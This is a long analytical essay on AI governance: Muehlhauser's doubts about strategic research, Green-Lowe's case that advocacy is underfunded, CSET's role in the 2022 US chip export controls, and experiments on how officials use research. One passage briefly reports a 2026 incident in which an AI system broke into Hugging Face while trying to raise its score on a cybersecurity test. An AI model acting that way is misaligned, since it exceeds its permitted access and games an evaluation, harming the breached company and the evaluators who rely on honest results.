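The best evidence against a large programme of strategic research comes from Muehlhauser himself, who reported in 2021 that he and several others had tried to do it for years and that it wasn't clear the field understood its goals much better as a result. Such work has to be correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to act on, and he thought it very hard to achieve all three.

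A commenter called weeatquince, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, was surprised to have seen almost none of the standard methods, such as listing plausible goals, planning for several scenarios or running tabletop exercises. When he asked people at the Oxford governance centre, CSET and similar places, they repeatedly told him that nobody was doing this work. He also thought some goals were easy to identify, such as making sure key decision-makers are well equipped when a crisis comes.

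Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work over the years, but that much of it was private and had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions. Even the goal of making governments better informed about AI lacked universal support, though some critics thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

Both of them may be right. Private memos are a poor test of what strategic research can achieve, because outsiders cannot find the mistakes or build on the results. Universities are good at slow, cumulative work, so the memos' failure is partly an argument for scholarship. But publication does not guarantee agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is public and does much of what weeatquince wanted, describing four scenarios for advanced AI and listing research questions for each. It starts from the view that the current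 course is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction, and recommends building the ability to halt advanced AI development. Readers who reject that view have little reason to accept the recommendation.

Muehlhauser advised that anyone who wanted to do strategic research should usually first study many subjects, talk to experienced people, and work in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Otherwise they would not know what those institutions can and cannot do. Or they could take a narrow question from someone who already had that experience. He also suggested preparing for a "crunch time", a period of perhaps 2 to 15 years in which people would make the most important decisions about AI. He guessed that it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, and that national security officials, big technology companies and perhaps a few chipmakers would make many of the key decisions.

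Spending ten years earning an institution's trust is sensible, but people who do so may also absorb its goals and then be less likely to ask whether those goals are good. Muehlhauser told them to keep studying in the meantime, which is hard in a busy government job.

Some of the research Muehlhauser had found most informative was not especially philosophical, including forecasts of AI progress by OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, and CSET's work on the semiconductor supply chain. By April 2023 he had 12 policy goals that he tentatively favoured, including licences for the most advanced AI models and tracking of cutting-edge chips. He warned that any of them could turn out to be harmful. To explain what had led him to these goals, he said only that "much has changed" and mentioned recent advances in AI. The post cites a survey of experts on intermediate goals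 but explains little of his reasoning, so it's unclear how much he had learned from research and how much from watching events.

### Dafoe's model as a case for Washington

Most of the assets on Dafoe's list are easier to acquire near the people who make decisions. An analyst at CSET meets officials, learns what they can do and may later join them. Dafoe wanted the field to be a "metropolis" with close links to computer science, social science and government, not an "isolated island". If he is right that only a fifth of the value lies in the written product, it matters less that a brief is shallow, as long as its author is becoming an expert.

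That condition matters because a researcher who answers a new question every fortnight may get to know many officials without learning any subject well. Saif Khan's career suggests that researchers can develop deeper expertise at a Washington think tank. He built up his expertise in Washington, and it outlasted his first reports, as Dafoe would expect. In January 2026, well after his long study of chipmaking, he was a lead author of Toner, Beers and colleagues' *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a CSET workshop report on AI systems that do AI research. That August he helped to write a report on slowing AI for the Institute for Progress, another think tank.

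By then the old question about speed had become urgent. In July 2026 an AI system broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for such pacing.

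Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded on 6 August with 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the downsides, so they looked for "low-regret" policies that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proved unlikely. Two examples are a bigger budget for the government's AI testing centre and research into how rival countries could check the use of each other's AI chips. Marsh takes a similar approach and is confident mainly about a congressional committee on advanced AI and preparations for an agreement with China, including a registry of chips.

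Pursuing low-regret policies is a reasonable way to act without full strategic clarity, but it still requires strategy. Fist and colleagues also count extending America's AI lead over China as low-regret, because it would gain time and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Marsh, however, lists this goal among policies that might do more harm than good.

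## The case that advocates matter more than either kind of writing

Fist and colleagues' 23 recommendations joined a long list of AI policy proposals from researchers. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts, Jason Green-Lowe argued that the list was long enough and that the field mainly lacked people to promote it. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. The first post was partly an appeal for donations to CAIP, so he had a direct interest in the argument.

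Green-Lowe thinks that technical ideas about AI safety spread by themselves, because developers want AI that follows instructions, but that ideas for laws do not. A company that releases a risky model keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger, so it has good reason to resist any rule that would change this. He argues that officials and companies already understand the problem reasonably well, and that another paper won't change the incentive. He describes the value of governance work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy, so better ideas achieve almost nothing if P is close to zero.

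Proposals also compete for congressional staffers' limited time. Green-Lowe imagines a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic. That leaves one hour a year for each proposal, and probably only 20 to 30 minutes of real thought. In practice, staffers will spend far more than an hour on a bill near a vote, but may well spend none on a proposal that nobody brings to them.

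He found that many offices lacked basic facts. In December 2024, at least five were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a member's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. A good congressional explainer could cover both topics, but somebody has to get it to the person who needs it.

### Three researchers for every advocate

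Green-Lowe estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, he sorted people mostly by job title, counting "fellows" and "policy analysts" as researchers and "communications directors" and "government relations associates" as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out government employees, most professors and students, technical safety researchers, and anyone who opposed all AI regulation.

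He is confident that the true ratio is between 3 and 4, but he did not publish the list of names, so outsiders cannot easily check his count. He excluded CAIP's staff of ten because they were about to lose their jobs. If all ten counted as advocates, the ratio would fall to about 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio to about 4.

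Job titles are a rough guide to what people do. Helen Toner has testified to Congress but would probably be counted as a researcher by title. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by supposing that 200 researchers each spent 10% of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as professionals. They would add the equivalent of ten advocates, making the ratio of researchers to advocates about 180 to 65, or a little under 3.

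Green-Lowe thinks advocates should outnumber researchers, because research helps only by making advocates more effective. He says a building site with 1,000 workers can use a full-time surveyor, but two people building a house should both pick up hammers.

His formula supports a smaller change than he wants. If Q is proportional to the number of researchers and P to the number of advocates, the best split of the roughly 258 people is 129 of each, which gives a product about 48% higher than the present split. Advocates should outnumber researchers only if the field already has a stock of good ideas, or if extra researchers soon stop adding much. If the existing stock were worth as much as the work of 100 researchers, the best split would be 79 researchers and 179 advocates. The best split therefore depends heavily on how many of the existing ideas are ready to use.

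### Research, commentary, drafting and persuasion

Green-Lowe sorts governance work by how many steps separate it from a change in AI companies' incentives:

| Steps away | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government action | Passing a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Persuasion | Meeting officials, or giving a member of Congress questions for a hearing |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing a model bill or regulation |
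| 3 | Commentary on a policy, or a new policy idea | Arguing about how much computing power should trigger a rule |
| 4 | Theory, overviews and forecasts | RAND's 73-page study of whether AI could cause human extinction |

He wants most of the field to work on persuasion, with perhaps 10% or 20% on drafting. He calls the RAND study excellent research, but its main recommendation is more research, and he found nothing in it that a particular official could act on.

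On this scale, being in Washington does not bring a paper any closer to law. CSET's Map of Science would sit at step 4, and *Silicon Twist*, which argues for a particular kind of export control, at step 3. Remler's report on Chinese AI systems comes close to step 2 because it names agencies and gives deadlines and budgets. Green-Lowe praises a white paper from the Federation of American Scientists for similar reasons. The white paper doesn't contain a bill, but a legislator could ask Congress's lawyers to write one from it. American charities face limits on lobbying, but Green-Lowe points out that their research may still argue for a position if it sets out the facts fully and fairly.

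The scale measures how far a piece of work is from a law, not how much influence it has. Saif Khan's study of chipmaking equipment would be at step 4, yet its main idea became important in the debate over export controls. Green-Lowe accepts that the first study of a question can be enormously useful if many people are ready to act on it. But he doubts that the 200th study of AI risk can be that useful when only about 60 advocates can use it.

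### What an insurance bill would need

Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned policies", which are good ideas that nobody has worked out in detail or taken to politicians. One is to make AI developers buy insurance. Researchers led by the AI Objectives Institute had argued that insurance would make it less attractive for companies to underestimate their risks. But a congressional office can't introduce a bill that merely tells developers to be insured. The text would have to settle several things:

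- which developers need insurance, and the minimum amount
- how much of each loss the developer must pay itself
- which harms the policy must cover, and which it may exclude
- what backing the insurer needs, so that victims still get paid if a huge claim bankrupts it
- which agency checks the policies, and the penalty for not having one

CAIP supported an insurance requirement but never found a satisfactory minimum level of coverage. Elsewhere in the series, Green-Lowe values a human life at $1 million, which he considers conservative. On that basis, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $1 trillion, more than any insurer could realistically pay. A low minimum would leave the worst risks uncovered, but a high one might make insurance impossible to buy. He suggests that a researcher study how insurers handle such problems, draft a sample policy and ask an actuary to price it.

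It is hard to choose the right agency by reading alone. When CAIP promoted a different bill, to create an AI safety office, staffers kept asking which department would run it. CAIP's staff learned from talking to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, that the institute was not a regulator and did not want to enforce safety rules. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a new office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same thing in December 2024.

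Once these choices are made, the writing is fairly easy. A useful bill can be three pages long, and Congress's Office of Legislative Counsel will fix the formatting. The bill then needs sponsors, preferably from both parties, and has to pass committees and floor votes in both chambers. Green-Lowe thought that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not produce working regulations until October 2027.

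The insurance example supports his complaint about vague papers, but it weakens his claim that a lack of knowledge isn't the obstacle. Nobody could defend the bill in a meeting without knowing what the minimum should be, and working that out is research, even if few academics would choose to do it.

His list also has mistakes, or at least gaps. He says nobody had drafted a bill or regulation to give AI researchers more visas, but CSET's early visa proposals show that the idea had received much more attention than he suggests.

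### Whether researchers would make good advocates

Green-Lowe wants as many academic researchers as possible to become advocates, but he says good advocates are typically extroverts who quickly work out what strangers feel, and that such people rarely choose research. He argues that researchers can learn, just as a surveyor in a town with too many surveyors would get more houses built by spending six months learning carpentry. He thinks advocates can avoid doing harm mostly by being calm and polite and by listening, and he allows about four hours of training to stop them from sounding partisan. Researchers who can't or won't lobby could move one step down his scale, for example from theory to commentary, and spend 5% as long getting a paper to someone with power as they spent producing it.

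*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, restates Green-Lowe's case and relies on his 3.6 ratio. It also cites Broockman and Kalla's finding that ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods known, shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. That finding concerns voters rather than officials, but it suggests that one meeting with a busy aide will achieve very little. The post therefore recommends repeated contact from several independent groups, and one advocate for every researcher, or even three.

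Advocates also need research on what to say. CAIP wanted to speak frankly about catastrophe. But a former corporate lobbyist, commenting on the 2026 post, described a trial in which Social Change Lab tested messages about eleven AI harms on about 3,500 people. Messages about extinction resonated least, and people who read about AI in warfare became more worried about extinction than people who read about extinction.

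### The risks of campaigning too early or too openly

The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose view the 2026 post summarises, fears that a rush to act will leave bad policies that are hard to remove, and he prefers light regulation. Green-Lowe replies that the best policies are modest. They would require a developer to consult an outside party, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. CAIP's model bill also included an office to keep the technical thresholds up to date.

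Green-Lowe puts the cost of CAIP's policies at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. At $1 million per life, an extra 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the law would reduce the danger, and people worried about sign uncertainty think the law might increase it. Green-Lowe also thinks Muehlhauser's tentative support for some policies in 2023 is too cautious for 2025.

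Advocacy can also turn one party against a policy. A commenter argued that this happened after safety advocates worked with the Biden administration on its executive order on AI, which President Trump later repealed. Green-Lowe agreed that it was careless to push for an order with support from only one party, and said advocates should insist on sponsors from both. That advice is sensible, but it implies that experienced people got this wrong.

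A think tank that campaigns openly may also lose the trust that CSET and RAND value. Green-Lowe objects to groups that worry about catastrophe but present themselves as ordinary national security think tanks. He says officials who believe this presentation have no special reason to call these groups in an AI emergency, and officials who see through it won't trust them. His argument is too simple, because a record of reliable work can also give officials a reason to call an analyst. The head of CeSIA, who admits to having softened messages too, suggests that some groups work quietly with institutions while others campaign.

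### Reports that seem to persuade by themselves

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project about superintelligence arriving soon, reached a very large audience, including Vice President JD Vance. A commenter told Green-Lowe that research had taken up most of the effort and was instrumental to its success. Good research might also win over another scientist as influential as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns of its dangers.

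Green-Lowe answered that *AI 2027* was really an advocacy document. It tells a vivid story with a good and a bad ending, which pushes readers towards government oversight, and it keeps the research on secondary pages. As for the next Bengio, Green-Lowe would draw up a shortlist of promising scientists, talk to them, and then research whatever they were unsure about.

He is right about the format, but his answer makes his theory harder to test. If every persuasive report counts as advocacy, then by definition no research report can persuade anyone by itself. The people who spent most of their time on the background research would probably also count as researchers in his 3.6 ratio.

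Another commenter pointed out that Vance could read the report without changing what he did, and thought its authors should now spend more time meeting officials. A similar disagreement followed the 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In *ai 2040 plan a thread*, one person doubted that ordinary politicians would be persuaded by something so strange. Another guessed that their staffers read it, and that such reports raise the authors' status. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders might not have interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo if Kokotajlo had not written *AI 2027*. On this account, a report helps by giving its author the chance to persuade politicians in person.

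### Who pays for advocacy

CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Its former staff reviewed public grants and found that less than 2% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. A person familiar with the funders guessed 2.5% after allowing for unreported grants, or about $20 million out of $800 million a year. The plausible range is 1% to 15%.

Green-Lowe blames the big funders, which he says employ mostly academic researchers and evaluate grants too informally. CAIP's closure is only weak evidence for this. CAIP had hired too quickly, and two founding members had left early. Several people who knew the funders thought such problems mattered more than any dislike of advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed CAIP more than once, and Open Philanthropy had supported another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

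American tax law also favours research. Donors can deduct gifts to research charities but not to non-profits that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't easily fund those groups.

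## Whether officials act on such work

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, this was the most expansive export control action in decades. CSET researchers had recommended much of it, and several of them had since joined the government and worked on the rules. The chip controls are the best-documented case of officials acting on this kind of work, but it is hard to separate the influence of the papers from that of the researchers who joined the government.

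### What Khan proposed and what the government did

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, built on his research into the chipmaking equipment that China had to buy from the United States and its allies. He wanted China to keep importing its best chips so that the countries supplying them could decide who in China got them.

He recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan begin by restricting equipment for chip factories, above all lithography machines. If that was politically impossible or didn't work, Washington could restrict the American software that Chinese companies use to design chips. If either approach kept China dependent on imports, the allies could then refuse chips to buyers such as the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and human rights abusers.

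Khan also wanted officials to presume refusal whenever the buyer of equipment was a Chinese factory, because they judged most sales case by case and usually approved them. He then compared cut-offs based on chip generations, which the industry names in nanometres (nm), with lower numbers for more advanced chips. A cut-off at 5 nm would cost toolmakers nothing, since China had no factories at that level, but it would hold China back very little. A cut-off at 28 nm would affect a Chinese equipment market of about $7.5 billion in 2021, compared with $1.1 billion at 16 nm. Khan thought either 28 nm or 16 nm would be more effective in the long run than the broadest option, 45 nm.

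Gregory Allen analysed the government's rules soon after they came out in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. They match Khan's plan closely on equipment and much less closely on chips:

| | Khan's brief, January 2021 | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced Chinese factories | Presume refusal | Presume refusal |
| Cut-off for logic chips, which do calculations | 28 or 16 nm | About 16 nm |
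| Foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt them, with conditions | Require a licence, but do not presume refusal |
| AI chips | Monitor sales and refuse dangerous users, but allow civilian ones | Presume refusal for every buyer in China |
| Chips made abroad with American tools | Control them narrowly, if allies will not cooperate | Control advanced AI chips from the start |
| Allies | Act together or not at all | Act alone, then persuade them |

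Khan had warned that broad controls on chips "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry". Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year that Beijing gave its own industry. He wanted sellers of AI chips to report who was buying them. The government would then impose controls only on buyers who used AI for military purposes, or so unsafely or unethically that others might cut corners to keep up.

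On the most important question about chips, officials did what Khan's brief had advised against. They blocked exports to China of any chip above certain limits on computing speed and on the speed of its connections to other chips, even if the buyer was an American company with a data centre there. Allen says they did this because selective bans had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, but the university bought them through shell companies and went on building supercomputers with them.

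They also went ahead before Japan and the Netherlands, which makes the best lithography machines, had agreed to join. Khan had pointed out that the Dutch ban on selling China the most advanced machines still left Chinese factories able to reach 7 nm, and he wanted to restrict the older "immersion" type as well. This turned out to be one of the most important parts of his plan, and Washington could not carry it out alone. The Netherlands did not agree to restrict the best immersion machines until March 2023. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that Huawei released a phone that September with a 7 nm chip, which the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made with older lithography equipment.

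### When officials made the decision

The Wire China reconstructed the decision in 2025 from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of whom would speak only anonymously. Together with CSET's publication dates, their account gives this order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Trump administration restricts American exports to Huawei |
| 2020 | It extends the restrictions to chips made abroad with American tools, and adds SMIC to a trade blacklist |
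| Winter 2020–21 | President Biden's incoming team gets instructions to start work on equipment controls |
| January 2021 | CSET publishes Khan's brief |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI recommends export controls |
| Early 2022 | Biden has approved the controls |
| June 2022 | CSET publishes *Silicon Twist* |
| August 2022 | China holds military exercises around Taiwan, and Commerce tells Nvidia it needs licences to sell its best chips to China |
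| 7 October 2022 | Commerce announces the full rules |

*Silicon Twist*, CSET's study of the Chinese military's chip orders, came out months after Biden had decided, so it cannot have prompted his decision. It may have helped officials settle details or defend the rules in public, but The Wire China does not mention it.

The early date for Biden's approval comes from officials' memories, though another story supports it. Two people recalled that at a Christmas party in 2021, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, asked why the United States shouldn't use against Russia the rule it was already planning to use against China. The rule lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology, and the United States applied it to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

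The timing also casts doubt on the influence of Khan's brief. If the instructions to work on equipment controls came during the presidential transition, they came before the brief or at about the same time. But CSET had already been making the argument. Carrick Flynn recommended tighter controls on the chip industry in a CSET paper of February 2020, and that September Jason Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support joint controls with allies on chipmaking equipment. Biden's advisers could have known the idea well without reading the January brief.

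China's exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit affected the timing of the policy more than the policy itself. A former official said the exercises created an "enabling environment" and made steps already under way more urgent. Officials also wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip.

### Huawei, the AI commission and other causes

The first Trump administration had used most of the legal tools that Biden's team later used. Its first restrictions on Huawei worked badly, because companies argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. Officials responded in 2020 with the rule on foreign-made products, and Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, complied. Khan cited TSMC's compliance as proof that the rule worked. The administration also pressed the Dutch to stop selling China their most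 advanced lithography machines.

China's leaders seem to have drawn their own conclusions even earlier. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* dates the decisive moment for them to April 2018, when the United States imposed severe export controls on the telecoms company ZTE. By the time CSET existed, both governments already treated chips as a national security issue. Some tightening of export controls under Biden was likely with or without CSET.

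The National Security Commission on AI is another possible cause. Chris McGuire, who led research there, told The Wire China that his colleagues had realised the United States had a "chokepoint" in the supply chain, and that the Huawei case had shown the government had the tools to use it. The commission recommended controls in a report of about 750 pages and wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In September 2022 Sullivan said a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, so the government went further than the commission too.

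The commission's influence is hard to separate from CSET's, because Matheny served on the commission while running CSET. Allen, who has followed the controls closely from CSIS, calls the two the most influential bodies outside government in working out the options. He may be right, but he does not say which mattered more, or how much officials would have done without either.

### Influence through jobs

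By 2021 McGuire had joined the administration, along with Matheny, Khan and two other CSET authors, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. They worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office. Khan started at the council in April, three months after his brief came out, and so was among the officials best placed to act on it.

Several former officials regard Chhabra as a key architect of the controls. He had to win the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and a former Commerce official said he knew "exactly what he was doing the day he got in". Outside researchers can recommend a rule in a paper, but they do not take part in the months of private argument about it. In 2023, for example, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, a model Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits. The other three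 departments and the White House refused. Few outsiders knew about the discussion, so they could hardly have influenced it.

The papers probably still helped. Khan's brief shows how much he had learned at CSET before he took office. This fits Dafoe's guess that about 80% of the value of such research comes from something other than the written product, though one case can't confirm the number. It is less clear that the papers got anyone hired. Matheny had already run an intelligence research agency and might well have got a senior post anyway.

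Presidents also tend to appoint people who agree with them. Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China, and Sullivan backed the chip controls. If they were looking for people who wanted such a policy, CSET supplied capable staff for a policy they had already largely chosen. CSET would then deserve more credit for how well and how quickly the administration carried out the policy than for the decision to adopt it.

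The controls themselves were of mixed quality. The 2022 rules were much more ambitious than the early restrictions on Huawei, but they also had loopholes. Nvidia stayed under the limits by slowing the connections between chips, and the Commerce Department needed a second set of rules a year later to ban the modified models. The department also lowered the limit on computing power by two thirds and extended the controls to more than 40 other countries. The CSET group's work probably led to broader and earlier controls than there would otherwise have been, though this is partly guesswork.

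### How much survived a change of president

The controls kept expanding while the officials who wrote them were in office. In December 2024 Commerce restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and blacklisted another 140 companies. In January 2025, days before Biden left, it issued the diffusion rule, a complicated worldwide system for AI chip sales.

President Trump's second administration rescinded the diffusion rule that May. In April Trump had fired David Feith, his own appointee as the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and the administration later closed Feith's directorate, which had shaped the controls under Biden. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff. One former official suggested that the government no longer had the technical experts it needed for export controls.

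Then, in August 2025, the administration reversed its own recent ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. By July 2026 it was also licensing sales of the H200, a stronger chip that had been under export controls since 2023, as The Wire China reports. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Few H200s had reached China, mainly because Beijing was blocking its own companies from importing them.

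Khan opposed this loosening. When Trump suggested in 2025 that he might allow a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip, Khan said that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy". His position had evidently hardened since 2021, when he wanted to let civilian buyers have advanced chips. In his brief, he had suggested offering China looser export controls if it ended its subsidies, though he also warned against using controls for purely economic ends.

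The written rules lasted better than the judgement behind them. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 kept the existing controls and called for new ones on components for chipmaking equipment, and in August Commerce made it harder for foreign chipmakers to send equipment to their factories in China. But an administration can change what it licenses in a few weeks without repealing anything. Khan had complained in 2021 that a licence requirement has little effect if officials approve most applications.

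More evidence about the Chinese military might not have prevented the change. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, calls the military reason for the controls "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and thinks the controls are really about economic competition. CSET's purchase records can show officials that the Chinese military wants American chips, but they are of little use in persuading someone who thinks the military will get what it needs anyway.

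### A trial in Congress

One policy, however well documented, cannot show how often research influences officials. Experiments can measure this better because researchers choose at random who gets the information. In 2021, *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reported what they believed was the first such trial with the US Congress.

The trial randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. In one group, trained staff asked each office what it was working on and what evidence it needed, then arranged meetings with researchers who knew the subject. The researchers could follow up with briefs, fact sheets, testimony or comments on a draft bill, but they could not lobby. The other offices got publicly available research materials. The trial is unusually relevant to think tanks because it compared personal contact to documents alone,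 but it covered only policy on children and families.

Crowley's team surveyed the offices about six months later. Those that had the meetings put 7% more value on research as a way of understanding issues, but no more value on using it to make specific decisions or to defend positions they already held. The team also read the bills that the offices introduced in the first six months. Of the 405 bills on children and families, 108 contained language about research. The share of offices with at least one such bill was 23.3% higher in the group that had meetings.

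The article does not make clear whether the 23.3% figure is a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. About 65% of all the offices introduced such a bill. Assuming equal-sized groups, the rates were roughly 77% against 54% if the figure is in points, or 72% against 58% if it is relative. Either would be a large effect for a few meetings.

But the measure is generous, because a bill counted if it cited a study or merely called for more research. Such a bill can still be a bad idea, and most bills never become law. Crowley and colleagues show that contact with researchers changed what staff wrote, but not that it changed what the government did.

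### Two experiments with Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured what governments did. They worked with a national association of Brazilian municipalities, which held a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The team randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained several experiments in which such letters had increased payment, and the mayors took home a short policy brief.

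Between 15 and 24 months later, the team asked local officials whether their town was sending reminders. Among towns whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were. Attending the session raised the figure by 10 percentage points, or about a third. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised it by about 0.379 × 10, or just under 4 points. A think tank that invites officials to an event should probably expect an effect closer to the smaller number, since it cannot make them attend.

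The team could not tell exactly why the session worked. Some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters exist, or been prompted to think about unpaid taxes. A recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well. If so, much of the benefit came from someone suggesting a good idea, which matters for the dispute between researchers and advocates.

In a separate experiment, researchers asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to predict the effect of a programme for young children, and offered to sell them the results of real studies. Officials paid with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and gave up about $36 worth on average. When they saw a result, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter of officials did not change theirs at all. The researchers found no sign that officials gave more weight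 to results that confirmed what they already thought.

Officials trusted larger studies more, but not by enough. An official who gives a study a weight of w, between 0 and 1, gives the remaining 1 − w to their earlier opinion. If only sample size affects a study's precision, the ratio w/(1 − w) should rise in proportion to the number of people studied. A study from Colombia was 10.9 times as large as one from Jamaica, but the officials' ratio for it was only 1.8 times as high, so they either trusted the small study too much or the large one too little. American officials who react in the same way would make too little of the difference between a brief based on 24 contracts and one based on thousands.

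### What national security officials say they use

The officials in these experiments dealt with schools, families and taxes. Paul Avey and Michael Desch of the University of Notre Dame surveyed a group closer to AI policy, senior national security officials who had served under Bill Clinton and both presidents Bush. They found contact details for 915 and got usable answers from 234. *2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch, 2013) gives the full results, and a journal article followed in 2014.

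Officials had clear preferences about methods:

| Kind of research | Share who called it very useful |
|---|---|
| Area studies, such as research on one country | 66% |
| Case studies of current events | 60% |
| Historical case studies | 54% |
| Policy analysis | 53% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% |
| Theoretical analysis | 5% |
| Formal (mathematical) models | 4% |

This favours a centre that translates Chinese documents and employs people who can read them. It seems less favourable to one that builds datasets, though the officials' comments suggest that they mostly disliked statistical tests of academic theories. Several praised opinion polls, which are also quantitative, and a count of Chinese chip orders is probably more like a poll than a regression in a political science journal.

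Most officials used research indirectly. Of those who related its arguments to their work, 69% said the arguments gave them intellectual background, and only 13% said they applied directly. Newspapers were a very important source for 64% of officials, compared with 18% for academic books and articles. Officials most often wanted scholars to contribute as informal advisers, a role 87% chose.

When Avey and Desch asked officials for examples of useless research, one named any paper longer than 10 to 15 pages. Khan's "policy brief" was nearly 40 pages long, not counting appendices. Its length did little harm, presumably because officials who needed its contents could ask Khan.

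Avey and Desch concluded in their 2014 article that the gap between scientific scholarship and officials' needs grows with an official's rank and education. The officials were doubtful about technical methods, but most of them wanted advice from the people who use those methods. A commentator in LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014) therefore went too far in taking the finding to mean that the more policymakers know about a subject, the less they believe experts.

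The survey has limits. People may not remember what influenced them, or may not want to admit it. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* adds that the respondents were fairly senior and overwhelmingly from the Defense Department, although junior staff often do the reading. They had also served before AI was a major concern. A later survey, described in *Policymaker Report 2022* from the TRIP research project at the College of William and Mary, included people from the Obama and Trump administrations, but only about 8% replied.

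### How far the results apply to AI

The Brazilian result is likely to be far too optimistic for a policy like the chip controls. A mayor can send reminder letters cheaply, on their own authority and with little opposition. The chip controls needed four departments, a broad reading of existing law and two reluctant allies, and they hurt some of America's most valuable companies. China's share of Nvidia's revenue, for example, fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024. The Brazilian result is a better guide to small, inexpensive decisions, such as the choice of terms in an agency's document, which Toner credits to a CSET explainer.

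The evidence also differs. Mayors heard about experiments that had tested the same policy elsewhere. Nobody can run such an experiment on an AI catastrophe or on denying chips to a rival power, so officials have to rely much more on their trust in the analyst. That makes relationships more important in AI policy and officials easier to mislead.

The finding from Congress should apply best to CSET, which briefs the same kind of staff in much the same way. On AI too, personal contact probably has more influence than an emailed report. A think tank could test this by offering briefings on an AI bill to a random half of the offices that want one, then comparing the two halves' questions and proposed amendments. None of these studies tests how CSET influenced the chip controls, by training people who then took government jobs. That may be the most powerful way to influence policy, but it depends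 heavily on which party wins the next election.

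## Whether the work is reliable without journal peer review

Officials rarely have time to check the analysis they rely on, so it matters who checked it beforehand. Most work in this field never goes through a journal. Think tanks mostly arrange their own reviews, and other authors post papers on arXiv, a website where researchers publish before journal review or instead of it.

### Who checks a paper before it comes out

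| | Who picks the reviewers | Who can stop publication | How long it takes | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | An editor, usually from outside the authors' institution | The editor | Months, and sometimes over a year | The final paper, but seldom the reviews |
| RAND | Its standards don't say | Its standards don't say | Its standards don't say | The standards, and who paid for the study |
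| CSET | Its reports don't say | CSET, as its own publisher | Its reports don't say | Most reviewers' names, but not their comments |
| arXiv | Nobody, for most papers | Moderators and staff | Usually a few days | The paper and its earlier versions |

A journal's main advantage is that the person who can reject the paper doesn't work with its authors and doesn't need it published before a vote in Congress. But journal reviewers mostly read the argument and seldom open the raw data, and journals publish plenty of mistakes. Reviewers are probably better at catching a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence than a miscounted table.

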